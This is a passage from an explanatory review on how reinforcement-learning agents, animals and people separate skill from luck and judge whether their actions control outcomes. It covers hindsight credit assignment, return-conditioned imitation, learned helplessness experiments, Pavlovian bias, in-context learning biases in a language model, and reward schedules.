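Pendharkar separately varied whether the agent's action changed the patch and whether the reward depended on it. A method designed to pick out controllable features did no better when the reward depended on the patch than when it didn't. It recovered a controllable patch with 67% accuracy on average, mostly because one run in three succeeded, and it never recovered an uncontrollable one. The method that also learned from reward kept the patch when the reward depended on it and dropped it otherwise, whether or not the agent could control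 it.

A little information about reward helped far more than a larger network. When Pendharkar increased the size of the internal summary from 16 numbers to 1,024, the accuracy of a method that learned only by prediction rose from 51% to 56%. With rewards attached to 2% of the training examples, accuracy was 77%, and with 5% it was 100%.

So an agent can ignore uncontrollable reward, but it shouldn't automatically ignore uncontrollable observations. In the trading task, for example, the uncontrollable price is the only thing the agent has to learn about. In Dietterich and colleagues' experiments, the agents learned from the reduced reward but still saw the whole state.

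### Dividing a return into skill and luck

All these methods look for variables that the agent can't control at any point in a task. But luck also affects things the agent controls. For example, a gambler chooses whether to bet, though winning the bet depends on chance.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the return of a single episode into what the agent would get on average, what its actions added, and what chance added. They treat chance as a second player, called nature, who picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. The agent's contribution at each step is the advantage of its action:

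A(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s)

Nature's contribution is the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the average value of the states that could have followed:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

At each step, A + B equals the reward plus the change in value, V(s′) − V(s). When we add up all the steps, the intermediate values cancel. Without discounting, what remains is

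G = V(s₀) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s₀ is the starting state.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 1 or −6 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −2.5 on average. If the agent picks each option half the time, its average return is −0.75, and its possible episodes divide up like this:

| What happened | Average | Skill | Luck | Return |
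|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the safe option | −0.75 | +1.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Gambled and won | −0.75 | −1.75 | +3.5 | 1 |
| Gambled and lost | −0.75 | −1.75 | −3.5 | −6 |

The first two episodes have the same return, but in the second the agent made a bad choice and got away with it.

An action can also cause a reward through luck rather than skill. Pan and Schölkopf give the example of two people picking lottery numbers, where one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but every choice had the same expected payout, so the winning choice had an advantage of zero.

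"Skill" here means doing better than one's own average. Once the agent always takes the safe option, its average return is 1 and its skill is zero, even though it is playing perfectly. Predictable reward that the agent can't control, such as a pellet every second, counts as part of the average rather than as luck.

### Judging an action in hindsight

An agent can't calculate its luck directly, because it sees only the state that followed its action and not the other states that could have followed. But it often learns something afterwards that shows how lucky it was. The usual baseline doesn't include this information, because it predicts reward only from what the agent knew before it acted.

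*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a game of soccer with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice knew nothing about Megan and expected even odds, so if a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, her baseline is 0 and the win gives her an advantage of +1. A policy gradient update would then make everything she did more likely, including her mistakes.

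After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. If teams with Megan win 90% of their games, their average reward is 0.8. With 0.8 as the baseline, the win gives Alice an advantage of only 0.2. She is allowed to use this information because Megan's ability doesn't depend on how Alice played.

However, Alice can't include everything she learns in the baseline. If it included the final score, it would predict the reward perfectly, so the advantage would always be zero and she would learn nothing from any game. Mesnard and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness, because the agent treats every outcome as chance.

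The rule is that the hindsight information, Φ, must be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent acted. They prove that the average update is then still correct, and that the prediction error is no larger than with the usual baseline:

E[(G − V(s, Φ))²] ≤ E[(G − V(s))²]

Here G is the return from the action onwards. To find suitable information, the method trains one network to summarise the whole episode and another to predict the action from that summary. The first network has to predict the return while revealing as little as possible about the action in its summary.

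The first test of the hindsight method used a simple task. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and has to repeat it. It loses the square of its error, and random noise changes the reward. It then gets feedback that mixes the number, its answer and the noise. As the noise increased, ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the hindsight method was almost unaffected. However, the hindsight method did worse with very little noise than with more, because its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed some of its own results to chance.

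A harder task has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, which earns nothing, and collect ten apples in the second. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In one version, the value of an apple is randomly set to 1 or 10 for each episode, so ten apples bring in either 10 or 100 points. This variation hides the single point that the agent gets from using the key. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, and the hindsight method reached that rate much faster. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

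A more recent method keeps the luck the same while changing the action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) takes its name from the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. In its 100-step test task, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does after its first action.

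The method estimates how the return would have differed if the agent had acted differently under the same random noise, so the noise cancels out. On the branch where luck determined the outcome, it correctly gave the last action no credit. Several existing methods did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the method did better than all of them with added noise of standard deviation 3.

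### Why copying successful records fails

The harm from confusing skill with luck is especially clear when an agent learns by imitating successful records. In 2019, researchers began to train policies by treating reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. The best-known method of this kind, the Decision Transformer, followed in 2021 and uses the same kind of neural network as language models. It learns from past episodes to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. When a user asks for a high return, it picks the actions that usually came before one.

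This works well when chance plays little part. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how it fails otherwise. Its example has a safe option that gives a reward of 1, a gamble that gives 1 half the time and averages −2.5, as in the table above, and a second gamble that never gives exactly 1.

Suppose we have 1,200 records from an agent that picked each option equally often. All 400 records of the safe option have a return of 1, and so do 200 of the 400 records of the first gamble. If we ask the trained policy for a return of 1, it imitates these 600 records, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

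(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data would not help. The policy would only learn more precisely that a third of the records with a return of 1 came from gambling. It never imitates the 200 losing gambles, so it treats the gamble as if it always wins.

Asking a policy for a higher reward can lower the reward it gets on average. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes an example where one action always gives a reward of 10, and another has a 1% chance of giving 100 and otherwise gives nothing. A policy asked for 100 always picks the second action and gets 1 on average.

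The result also depends on how the recorded player behaved. Yang and colleagues consider two slot machines, one that pays 90% of the time and one that pays 10%. If the recorded player used the better machine only 10% of the time, 9% of all plays were wins on the better machine (0.1 × 0.9) and 9% were wins on the worse one (0.9 × 0.1). A policy that imitates only the winning plays therefore uses both machines equally and wins half the time, whereas always using the better machine would win 90% of the time.

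Q-learning and similar methods avoid this problem because they average over all the results of an action, including the losses. Paster and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning, a variant designed to learn from a fixed dataset, always took the safe option.

### Separating luck from the records

Both papers proposed ways to keep the simplicity of imitation. ESPER, the method of Paster and colleagues, sorts the records into groups and replaces each record's return with the average return of its group. The groups must reflect how the agent behaved but not what happened by chance. One network assigns the groups, and a second predicts each next state. The first network adjusts the groups until knowing a record's group no longer improves the prediction.

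In the gambling example, winning and losing gambles have to share a group, because separate groups would reveal the result. So all records of the first gamble get the label −2.5, and all records of the safe option get 1. A policy trained on these labels always takes the safe option when we ask it for 1.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on Connect Four, a game in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the records came from a player who kept dropping pieces there, hoping the opponent would not block them. An agent that imitated wins would therefore imitate some that came from luck. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. The Decision Transformer averaged 0.80 at best, a simpler network trained in the same way averaged 0.24, and ESPER averaged 0.99.

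In a version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the best scores out of 1 were 0.57 for the Decision Transformer, 0.70 for conservative Q-learning and 0.81 for ESPER. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how its two networks happen to train.

Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the original theory behind ESPER. The theory assumed it was enough for the groups to give no information about the next state beyond what the current state and action give. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires that the groups give no information about the next state beyond what the whole history gives, and that the policy have memory. They report that the simpler version still works well in practice.

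Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER accounts for chance in the next state but not in the reward, and that it can mix up different strategies with the same average return. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right with equal success, a policy given only the average return may imitate a mix of the two.

In their own method, the policy receives a learned description *z* of how the rest of the episode goes, instead of a return. At every step, *z* must contain no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history and the current action already provide:

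I(z; rₜ | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(z; sₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, and the two conditions mean that *z* may indicate that the agent will gamble, but not that it will win. A separate network estimates the average return for each *z*, and the agent follows the *z* with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return then equals the network's estimate, assuming that both conditions hold perfectly, the records reflect the real environment, and the networks make no errors.

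On the slot machines, the new method came close to the best possible result no matter how rarely the recorded player had used the better machine. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the records came from a fairly good player. When 70% of the recorded player's actions were random, the Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation, but the new method still performed reasonably well. Unlike Q-learning, it can't combine the good parts of several mediocre episodes into a better one.

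Two years later, Pan and Schölkopf used their division into skill and luck to learn from old records without imitating them. Their method jointly fits values, advantages and luck terms to the recorded returns. It requires the luck terms for each action to average to zero, so that a few lucky wins don't make a bad action look good.

They tested the method on five simplified Atari games. Including the luck terms made no difference in the games without chance. In the games with chance, the full method scored highest, a version without the luck terms came second, and a version that also ignored the effects of later actions did worst. Estimating the luck terms takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to train another network to learn which states could have followed each action and how likely each one was.

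## How do animals and people learn when outcomes do not depend on them?

Animals and people have to learn from experience whether their actions affect what happens to them, and what they learn in one place can change how they behave in another. Psychologists discovered this in experiments with electric shocks, and most of the animal evidence still comes from shocks rather than rewards.

### Learned helplessness

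In the 1960s, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs given shocks they couldn't escape later failed to learn a very easy way to escape. Either the shocks themselves or the lack of control might have harmed the dogs. To find out which, Maier and Seligman designed an experiment with three groups of eight dogs, which they describe in *Learned Helplessness* (1976).

Each dog in the first group lay in a hammock and could turn off the shocks by pressing a panel with its nose. Each dog in the second group was *yoked* to one in the first, meaning that it received the same number, length and pattern of shocks as its partner, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups quickly learned to escape, but six of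 the eight yoked dogs never did. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the difference between them must have come from whether they could control the shocks.

By 1969, researchers had tested about 150 dogs after inescapable shock. Two thirds failed to learn to escape, compared with about 5% of dogs that had received no earlier shocks. The dogs that failed could jump the barrier, and sometimes did so between shocks. Some escaped a shock once but then endured the next ones, whereas dogs with no earlier shocks learn quickly after a single success.

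In experiments, college students who had been unable to stop a loud noise later tended to sit through another noise that they could have ended by moving one hand. They also had trouble noticing their own successes. In one test, the letters of every anagram were scrambled in the same order. Students who had heard inescapable noise solved about seven anagrams in a row before they spotted the pattern, while the others solved about four.

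Maier and Seligman concluded that an animal can learn that outcomes are independent of its actions, meaning that ΔP is zero for everything it does. It then expects the same in new situations, so it has less reason to try and finds it harder to notice when trying works.

### Free food instead of shocks

If helplessness comes from learning that outcomes do not depend on one's actions, free food should produce it too. Baratta and colleagues note that the original theory predicted this, but few researchers have tested it.

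In a 1973 experiment that Maier and Seligman review, one group of pigeons pressed a treadle for food, a second got free food, and a third got very little food. All the birds then saw a key light up shortly before each time food arrived. The birds that had received free food were the slowest to start pecking the key. Critics replied that pecking the key didn't affect the food, so this was a poor test of whether the birds could learn to earn it. The free-food birds might also have learned to stand by the food hopper, which would keep them away from the key.

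A follow-up study addressed the first objection by requiring pigeons to press a treadle for food. Birds that had previously received free food again learned more slowly, and the gap was larger when each pellet took three presses. Some of the delay could still have come from birds waiting by the hopper. Maier and Seligman themselves warned that many experiments on how far helplessness spreads had other possible explanations.

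### What if animals learn control instead?

The original theory did not easily explain why the dogs recovered within two or three days of a single session of inescapable shock. If they had learned a general fact about their world, we would expect the effect to last longer.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They proposed that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, whether or not the animal can escape, and that learning it *has* control prevents the animal from becoming passive.

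Baratta and colleagues review the evidence, most of which comes from male rats. One rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a second, yoked rat receives the same shocks but cannot stop them. Long exposure to shock activates cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, which makes the rats passive. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex inhibits these cells.

Two experiments changed activity in the prefrontal region without changing the rats' control over the shocks. When researchers silenced the region in rats that could stop the shocks, the rats turned the wheel as well as before but later behaved like helpless ones. Rats that had no control later escaped normally if researchers had activated the region. The theory also explains the recovery, because the serotonin cells stay oversensitive for only a few days.

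Experience of control can protect an animal for much longer. Rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. Female rats were not protected, even though they learned to control the shocks by turning the wheel just as well as males did. Their brains relied more on a system associated with habits, and a drug that shifted them away from that system protected them.

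*Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) also associates perceived control with more prefrontal activity and less activity in the same serotonin cells.

The reversal weakens the case for expecting rewards to have the same effect. If prolonged shock causes the passivity, there is no obvious reason why free food should cause it too. The pigeons may have learned slowly for a different reason, such as expecting food to keep arriving regardless of what they did.

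### Control as a prior belief

Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan turned this kind of expectation into a mathematical theory, published in full in 2009. They treat an agent's expectation of control as a *prior*, a belief the agent holds before it has any evidence from the current task. An agent can carry a prior from one task to the next, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, use a simple version. If an agent has pulled a slot machine N times and received the payout r on N(r) of them, it predicts the next payout with

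P(r) = (α B(r) + N(r)) / (α + N)

Here B(r) is the agent's initial guess, which is that all payouts are equally likely. The number α sets how reliable the agent expects machines to be. If α is close to zero, the agent expects a machine to repeat its past payouts. If α is large, the agent's predictions depend little on past payouts.

Take a machine that can pay from 1 to 5 and has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. Next to it is an untried machine, with an expected payout of 3. With one pull left, the agent should choose the old machine. With two pulls left, the choice depends on α:

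| Prior belief | Start with the old machine | Start with the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are reliable (α close to 0) | 6.40 | 6.72 |
| Machines are unreliable (α = 5) | 6.21 | 6.16 |

An agent that expects reliable machines should try the new machine, because it can pull it again if it pays 4 or 5 and return to the old machine if it doesn't. An agent that expects unreliable machines can't make much use of a good first payout, so it stays with the old machine. That choice is sensible given its prior, but without exploring, the agent may never get the evidence that would change the prior.

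Huys and colleagues tested 17 healthy people and 15 people with depression in a simulated casino with 100 rooms. The machines were very noisy in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less reliable machines, and this relationship was much stronger in the second half. This fits the idea that some people keep expecting little control when their environment improves. But everyone saw the noisy rooms first, so the experiment can't show whether they caused the difference.

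This version of the theory also measures reliability rather than control. Huys and colleagues acknowledge the difference but used reliability because it made the mathematics manageable.

### Two ways to predict reward

If a light regularly comes on just before food arrives, a hungry pigeon starts pecking the light, even though pecking has no effect on the food. This is a *Pavlovian* response, which depends only on what the cue predicts, whereas an *instrumental* response depends on what the action achieves. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain predicts reward in both ways and gives more weight to whichever has predicted better.

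The Pavlovian predictor estimates the chance of reward after each cue *s*, θ(s). The instrumental predictor estimates it for each combination of cue and action, θ(s, a), so it can also capture how reward depends on the action. But it divides the same experience among more estimates, so each one is less accurate at first. When actions don't affect reward, the extra estimates only add error.

The weight *w* is the probability, given the evidence so far, that rewards are uncontrollable. After each outcome, its odds change according to how likely each predictor thought that outcome was:

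w / (1 − w) ← w / (1 − w) × P(outcome | Pavlovian) / P(outcome | instrumental)

For one cue, waiting might be rewarded 75% of the time and pressing a key 25% of the time. Someone who has tried both equally often will have a Pavlovian estimate of about 0.5 and an instrumental estimate for waiting of about 0.75. If they then wait and get a reward, the odds that rewards are uncontrollable are multiplied by 0.5/0.75, so they fall by a third.

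The weight then determines the value of each action:

V(press) = w θ(s) + (1 − w) θ(s, press)

V(wait) = (1 − w) θ(s, wait)

The Pavlovian predictor contributes only to the value of pressing, because expecting a reward tends to make animals and people act. For the cue in the example, pressing and waiting have equal values when *w* = 0.5. If *w* is higher, the person will tend to press, even though their instrumental estimates favour waiting.

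In the theory, a single *w* applies to the whole task, so an uncontrollable cue should also strengthen Pavlovian responses to the other cues. Dorfman and Gershman tested this prediction in two online experiments.

On each trial, participants saw one of three coloured squares and either pressed the space bar or waited. For one square, pressing was correct and earned a reward 75% of the time. For another, waiting was correct and earned a reward equally often. The third square was a decoy. In the low-control condition, it gave a reward 50% of the time whether people pressed or waited. In the high-control condition, pressing the space bar for this square earned a reward 80% of the time. The study measured Pavlovian bias as how much more accurate people were on the square that required pressing than on the one that required waiting.

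In the first experiment, each person did one condition, and Dorfman and Gershman kept 185 of 271 people for the analysis. In the second, each person did both conditions, and they kept 129 of 183. The Pavlovian bias was larger under low control in both experiments, by 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. Both effects were small and only just reached statistical significance. The exclusion rules also removed anyone who was correct on fewer than 30% of trials of any one type. This would exclude people who nearly always pressed when they should have waited, and those people may have had the strongest bias.

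The decoy is also a problem because it gave a reward 50% of the time in one condition and 80% in the other, so the conditions differed in how much people won as well as in how much control they had. Dorfman and Gershman reply that if more reward for pressing had made people more willing to press in general, the bias would have been larger under high control, but it was smaller.

This reply addresses only one version of the objection. People who win more often may also be more attentive, and so make fewer mistakes on the square that requires waiting. The 80% decoy was also more predictable than the 50% one. A better low-control decoy would produce a win 80% of the time whatever the person did, so people who pressed it would win equally often in both conditions.

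In *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences*, Raab, Goldway and colleagues found a similar effect in 90 people aged 8 to 27, who played a game with robots that gave or took tickets. Pavlovian bias was larger in the uncontrollable condition, mainly among adolescents, though the differences between age groups weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. The better outcome followed 80% of correct choices in the controllable condition and came 50% of the time in the uncontrollable one, so this experiment has the same problem with payouts.

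The order of the conditions mattered too. In fits of Dorfman and Gershman's model, people who began without control had a high Pavlovian weight that dropped once they gained control. Those who began with control had a low weight that barely changed when they lost control. We would expect this if people carry a prior from one task to the next.

A yoked design solves the payout problem. In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021), some participants intermittently received other people's outcomes. Dorfman and Gershman cite this experiment as evidence that losing control strengthens Pavlovian bias. The researchers also tested whether the groups differed in a brain rhythm associated with effortful control, but the direct comparison gave only weak evidence of a difference.

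Gershman and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments with brain recordings. A model whose Pavlovian weight changed during the task fitted people's choices better than models with a fixed weight, and the same brain rhythm was weaker when that weight was high. But activity in one prefrontal area rose as inferred control fell, which most earlier research would not have predicted. Neither experiment deliberately varied control, so "inferred control" here means the model's estimate of how much control each person believed they had.

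### Judging control when there is nothing to win

The task with shapes and colours by Ligneul and colleagues had no payouts, so payouts couldn't differ between conditions. Their best model of participants' behaviour compares an *actor*, which uses the person's own choice to predict the next shape, with a *spectator*, which doesn't. If a triangle appears after the actor gave it a probability of 0.8 and the spectator gave it 0.4, the difference of 0.4 counts as evidence of control. When a running average of these differences passes a threshold, the person relies more on the actor.

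In a later experiment, 54 people first did a different task with mild electric shocks. Half could learn to avoid the shocks that followed one of three cues by pressing the correct one of six buttons. The other half were yoked to them. Everyone then did the shapes task, without shocks.

The yoked group's threshold was 1.1 standard deviations higher, so they needed more evidence before they treated a rule as controllable. They predicted shapes about as accurately as the other group, which suggests that they hadn't lost interest. In their direct answers, though, the difference between the groups was small and significant only on a one-tailed test.

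This is better evidence than Dorfman and Gershman's that lack of control in one task can lower people's estimate of their control in another. However, the experiment had no group without shocks, so it doesn't show whether having no control raised the threshold or having control lowered it. Maier and Seligman's two theories differ on this point.

In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues turned the task into a game for 90 people aged 8 to 25. Two pilots flew between three islands. One flew to the island indicated by the colour of the plane the participant chose, and the other followed a fixed route. Participants knew both rules but not which pilot was flying. From any island, only one of the two planes could reveal which pilot it was, because the other would go to the same island with either pilot.

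Even the youngest children did better than chance, and accuracy improved with age. Older participants made better use of the informative choices, while younger ones relied more on evidence from random exploration. Differences in working memory explained part of this change.

### Seeing control where there is none

Participants of all ages in the pilot game were more accurate when they had control than when they didn't. They also needed more informative choices to recognize that their actions had no effect. Raab and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards believing they have control, though the colour rule may also have been easier to use.

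They give the example of a girl who gets dessert at home when she behaves well. At a friend's house, dessert comes every night however she behaves. She keeps behaving well there, so, like the rat that always presses its lever, she never finds out that her behavior makes no difference.

In a classic 1948 experiment, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinctive routines. One turned in circles, and another kept thrusting its head into a corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. He called this a kind of superstition. A policy gradient algorithm without a baseline can learn to keep choosing an arbitrary action in much the same way.

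Later observations count against this explanation for pigeons. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. Soon after food, the birds turned, walked about or did other things. As the next delivery approached, most of them pecked, even though they had seldom been pecking when food arrived in the early sessions. Accidental rewards should have strengthened whatever each bird was doing when food arrived, so different birds should have formed different habits. Pigeons naturally peck when they expect food, so much of the "superstition" looks like a Pavlovian response to the passing of time.

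Pavlovian responses can continue even when they prevent the animal from getting a reward. Dorfman and Gershman describe experiments in which pigeons learned to peck a light that came before food, and the experimenters then withheld the food whenever a bird pecked. The pigeons now had complete control, because they could get food every time by not pecking, but some of them kept pecking. In another experiment, newborn chicks had to walk away from a cup of food to get it, because the cup moved away when they approached. The chicks struggled to learn this and kept walking towards the cup.

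These results do not fit easily with the theory that the brain relies on the better predictor. Under that theory, cancelling the food should quickly provide strong evidence that the animal has control, and the pecking should fade. Dorfman and Gershman say that extending their model to cover such cases is still an open problem.

People can also overestimate their control when they know how a task works. In 1975, Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers, some of whom picked their own ticket while others were handed one. When she asked what price they would sell for, those who had picked their own said $8.67 on average and the others said $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Psychologists call this overestimation the *illusion of control*. Some research has found it less common among people with depression, which suggests that some apparent helplessness may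 be a more accurate judgement.

### Why people prefer to choose

Langer's result raises the question of whether people value choice for its own sake. In *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues let people either pick one of two images or take one that a computer picked. The images sometimes paid money. When the best image paid equally often under both options, 58 people chose to pick for themselves 64% of the time.

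In one part of the experiment, all the images paid half the time, so picking one gave people no control over their reward. They still chose to pick for themselves 65% of the time. In another part, the computer's image always paid, and so did one of the two images they could pick. Picking for themselves couldn't earn them more and could lose them money if they made a mistake, but they still did it 66% of the time.

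A second experiment measured how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. The better of the two images they could pick paid 75% of the time, and the researchers raised how often the computer's image paid. People became indifferent between the two options when the computer's image paid about 88% of the time, or 17% more often than their own better image. Even when it paid 95% of the time, 32 of 36 people still sometimes picked for themselves.

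Curiosity is a poor explanation for people's preference for choosing, because the preference didn't fade as they learned what each image paid. The preference was also just as strong when the payouts were certain. This counts against a second explanation, that people overvalue having options because they take the highest of several noisy estimates. That bias makes Q-learning overvalue states with more actions, but it should disappear when people know the payouts well. In a third experiment, the preference weakened when the researchers made the task seem less controllable. Munuera and colleagues conclude that people value personal control in itself.

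### Learning from chosen and imposed outcomes

People also learn differently from what they choose. Researchers measure this with a model that has two learning rates, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for outcomes that are worse:

V ← V + α₊(R − V) if R > V, and V ← V + α₋(R − V) if R < V

Valérian Chambon and colleagues used such models in 2020 to study people choosing between two options. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. After their own choices, people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. When they also saw the outcome of the option they had not chosen, they learned more from bad surprises about it. Both patterns favour the choice they had just made. When the option was chosen for them, they learned equally from good and bad surprises.

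Schubert and colleagues then gave similar tasks to Claude v1.3, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. The model read a list of past results from two slot machines and chose which to play next. Nobody retrained it between choices, so it could learn only from the text in its prompt.

In one task, half the results came from machines the model had chosen, and the text attributed the other half to "someone else". The best-fitting learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 when results were better than expected and 0.08 when they were worse. A single learning rate fitted best for the other player's results. The model also resembled people in learning more from bad surprises than from good ones about machines it hadn't chosen.

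The difference between 0.35 and 0.08 has a large effect. If a machine wins or loses one point with equal probability, its true average is zero. A learner with these two rates would value it at about +0.63 in the long run:

2 × 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.08) − 1 ≈ 0.63

A learner that used the same learning rate for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes would estimate a machine's value correctly on average. An agent that learned more from the better-than-expected outcomes, but only when it made the choice, would overrate a machine it had chosen itself but not one it had only watched someone else play.

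The two cases differed in more than whether the wording suggested agency. According to the instructions, the other player's points didn't count towards the model's total. The other player also tried both machines equally often, while the model mostly played the one it preferred. Either of these differences could have affected the learning rates. The results also come from a single model that is now several generations old.

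Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks to earn as much as possible on tasks of this kind and found the same three patterns. They suggest that learning more from good surprises may therefore be rational rather than a mistake.

The two apparent learning rates may reflect something other than biased beliefs, such as a tendency to stay with a machine after a win. When the researchers trained the networks, they drew each machine's chance of winning at random, with all values equally likely. An ideal learner in that situation would count wins and losses and give them equal weight, so if networks that come close to ideal learning still appear to have two different rates, biased beliefs may not be the cause. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could produce the pattern, and the same doubt applies to learning rates inferred from people's choices.

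## How does a reward schedule change what is worth doing?

In most of the experiments above, people made one choice at a time and then saw its outcome. A rat with a lever can press as often as it likes, so it also has to choose how fast to press. Whether pressing faster is worth the effort depends on the *schedule of reinforcement*, the rule that determines when a response produces a reward.

On a *ratio* schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. On an *interval* schedule, a reward becomes available after some time, and the next response collects it. On a *time* schedule, the reward arrives whether or not the animal responds. The number or the wait can be fixed or random:

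| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio 30** | Every 30th response earns a pellet | Each response has a 1 in 30 chance |
| **Interval 60 s** | The first response after 60 seconds earns a pellet | The same, but the wait varies and averages 60 seconds |
| **Time 60 s** | A pellet arrives every 60 seconds | Pellets arrive at random, 60 seconds apart on average |

### How reward rate depends on response rate

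Suppose a rat presses B times a minute. On a ratio schedule that requires n presses per pellet, it earns B/n pellets a minute.

On a random interval schedule, each pellet involves two waits. If pellets become available at rate λ, the first wait averages 1/λ minutes. The rat then takes another 1/B minutes on average to press, assuming it presses at random times. Its reward rate is therefore

1 / (1/λ + 1/B) = λB / (λ + B)

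Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, derive the same formula for animals foraging for food that regrows after they take it. On a random time schedule, the reward rate is λ.

| Schedule | Pellets a minute at 30 presses | Pellets a minute at 60 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratio 30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Random interval 60 s | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Random time 60 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |

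Pressing twice as fast doubles the reward on the ratio schedule, but on the interval schedule the 1,800 extra presses an hour bring in only about one extra pellet. The rat still has a lot of control over its reward when it presses slowly, because going from no presses to one a minute raises the reward from nothing to half a pellet a minute.

ΔP for a single press doesn't capture this difference. At 30 presses a minute, about one press in 30 earns a pellet on either schedule, and no pellet comes without a press. But on the interval schedule, most successful presses collect a pellet that the next press would have collected two seconds later. As with the can-collecting robot, we have to compare total rewards rather than the next reward.

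### Do animals respond faster on ratio schedules?

They usually do, even when researchers match the number of rewards per minute or the chance that a response earns one. There are two main explanations.

Interval schedules reward pausing. If a pellet becomes available once a minute on average, a press after a one-second pause has a 1.7% chance of earning it, and a press after a ten-second pause has a 15% chance. Pellets therefore tend to follow long pauses, so the animal may learn to pause. On a random ratio schedule, the chance is the same after any pause.

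The other explanation, which William Baum proposed in 1973, is that animals are sensitive to the correlation between how much they respond and how much reward they get. This correlation is usually stronger on ratio schedules.

A *regulated-probability interval* schedule can separate the two. It sets the chance of reward for the next response at

P = t / (mT)

where T is the intended average time between rewards and t is the total length of the animal's last m pauses. Suppose T is 10 seconds and m is 10. If the last ten pauses took 5 seconds in all, the next response has a 5% chance of reward, and if they took 10 seconds, it has a 10% chance. Either way, a reward comes about every 10 seconds. The current pause doesn't affect the chance, so this schedule doesn't favour long pauses, but responding faster doesn't bring more reward either. If pauses explain the difference, animals should respond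 as fast on it as on a ratio schedule. If the correlation matters too, they should respond more slowly.

*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) compared three groups of 12 rats. One group pressed a lever on a random ratio of 20, and a second, yoked group earned pellets at about the same rate on the regulated schedule. These two groups did not detectably differ in how fast they pressed. A third group pressed more slowly after a switch to an ordinary random interval schedule, also with a matched reward rate. These results support the explanation based on pauses.

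However, the statistical tests counted each rat's last three sessions as separate observations, which makes the evidence from 12 rats per group look stronger than it is. The third group's reward rate had also just fallen from 3.6 to 1.6 pellets a minute when its schedule changed. That drop might have slowed the rats by itself, although all the rats had three sessions of free pellets between schedules to reduce carry-over.

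An experiment with people supported the correlation instead. Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*, had students insert virtual coins into dispensers to win sweets. During training, the 36 students in the analysis responded at similar rates on every schedule, perhaps because pressing a space bar takes so little effort. They then had three minutes to divide their coins between a ratio dispenser and a regulated one. They put more coins into the ratio dispenser, even though 8% of coins had won a sweet in both dispensers during training.

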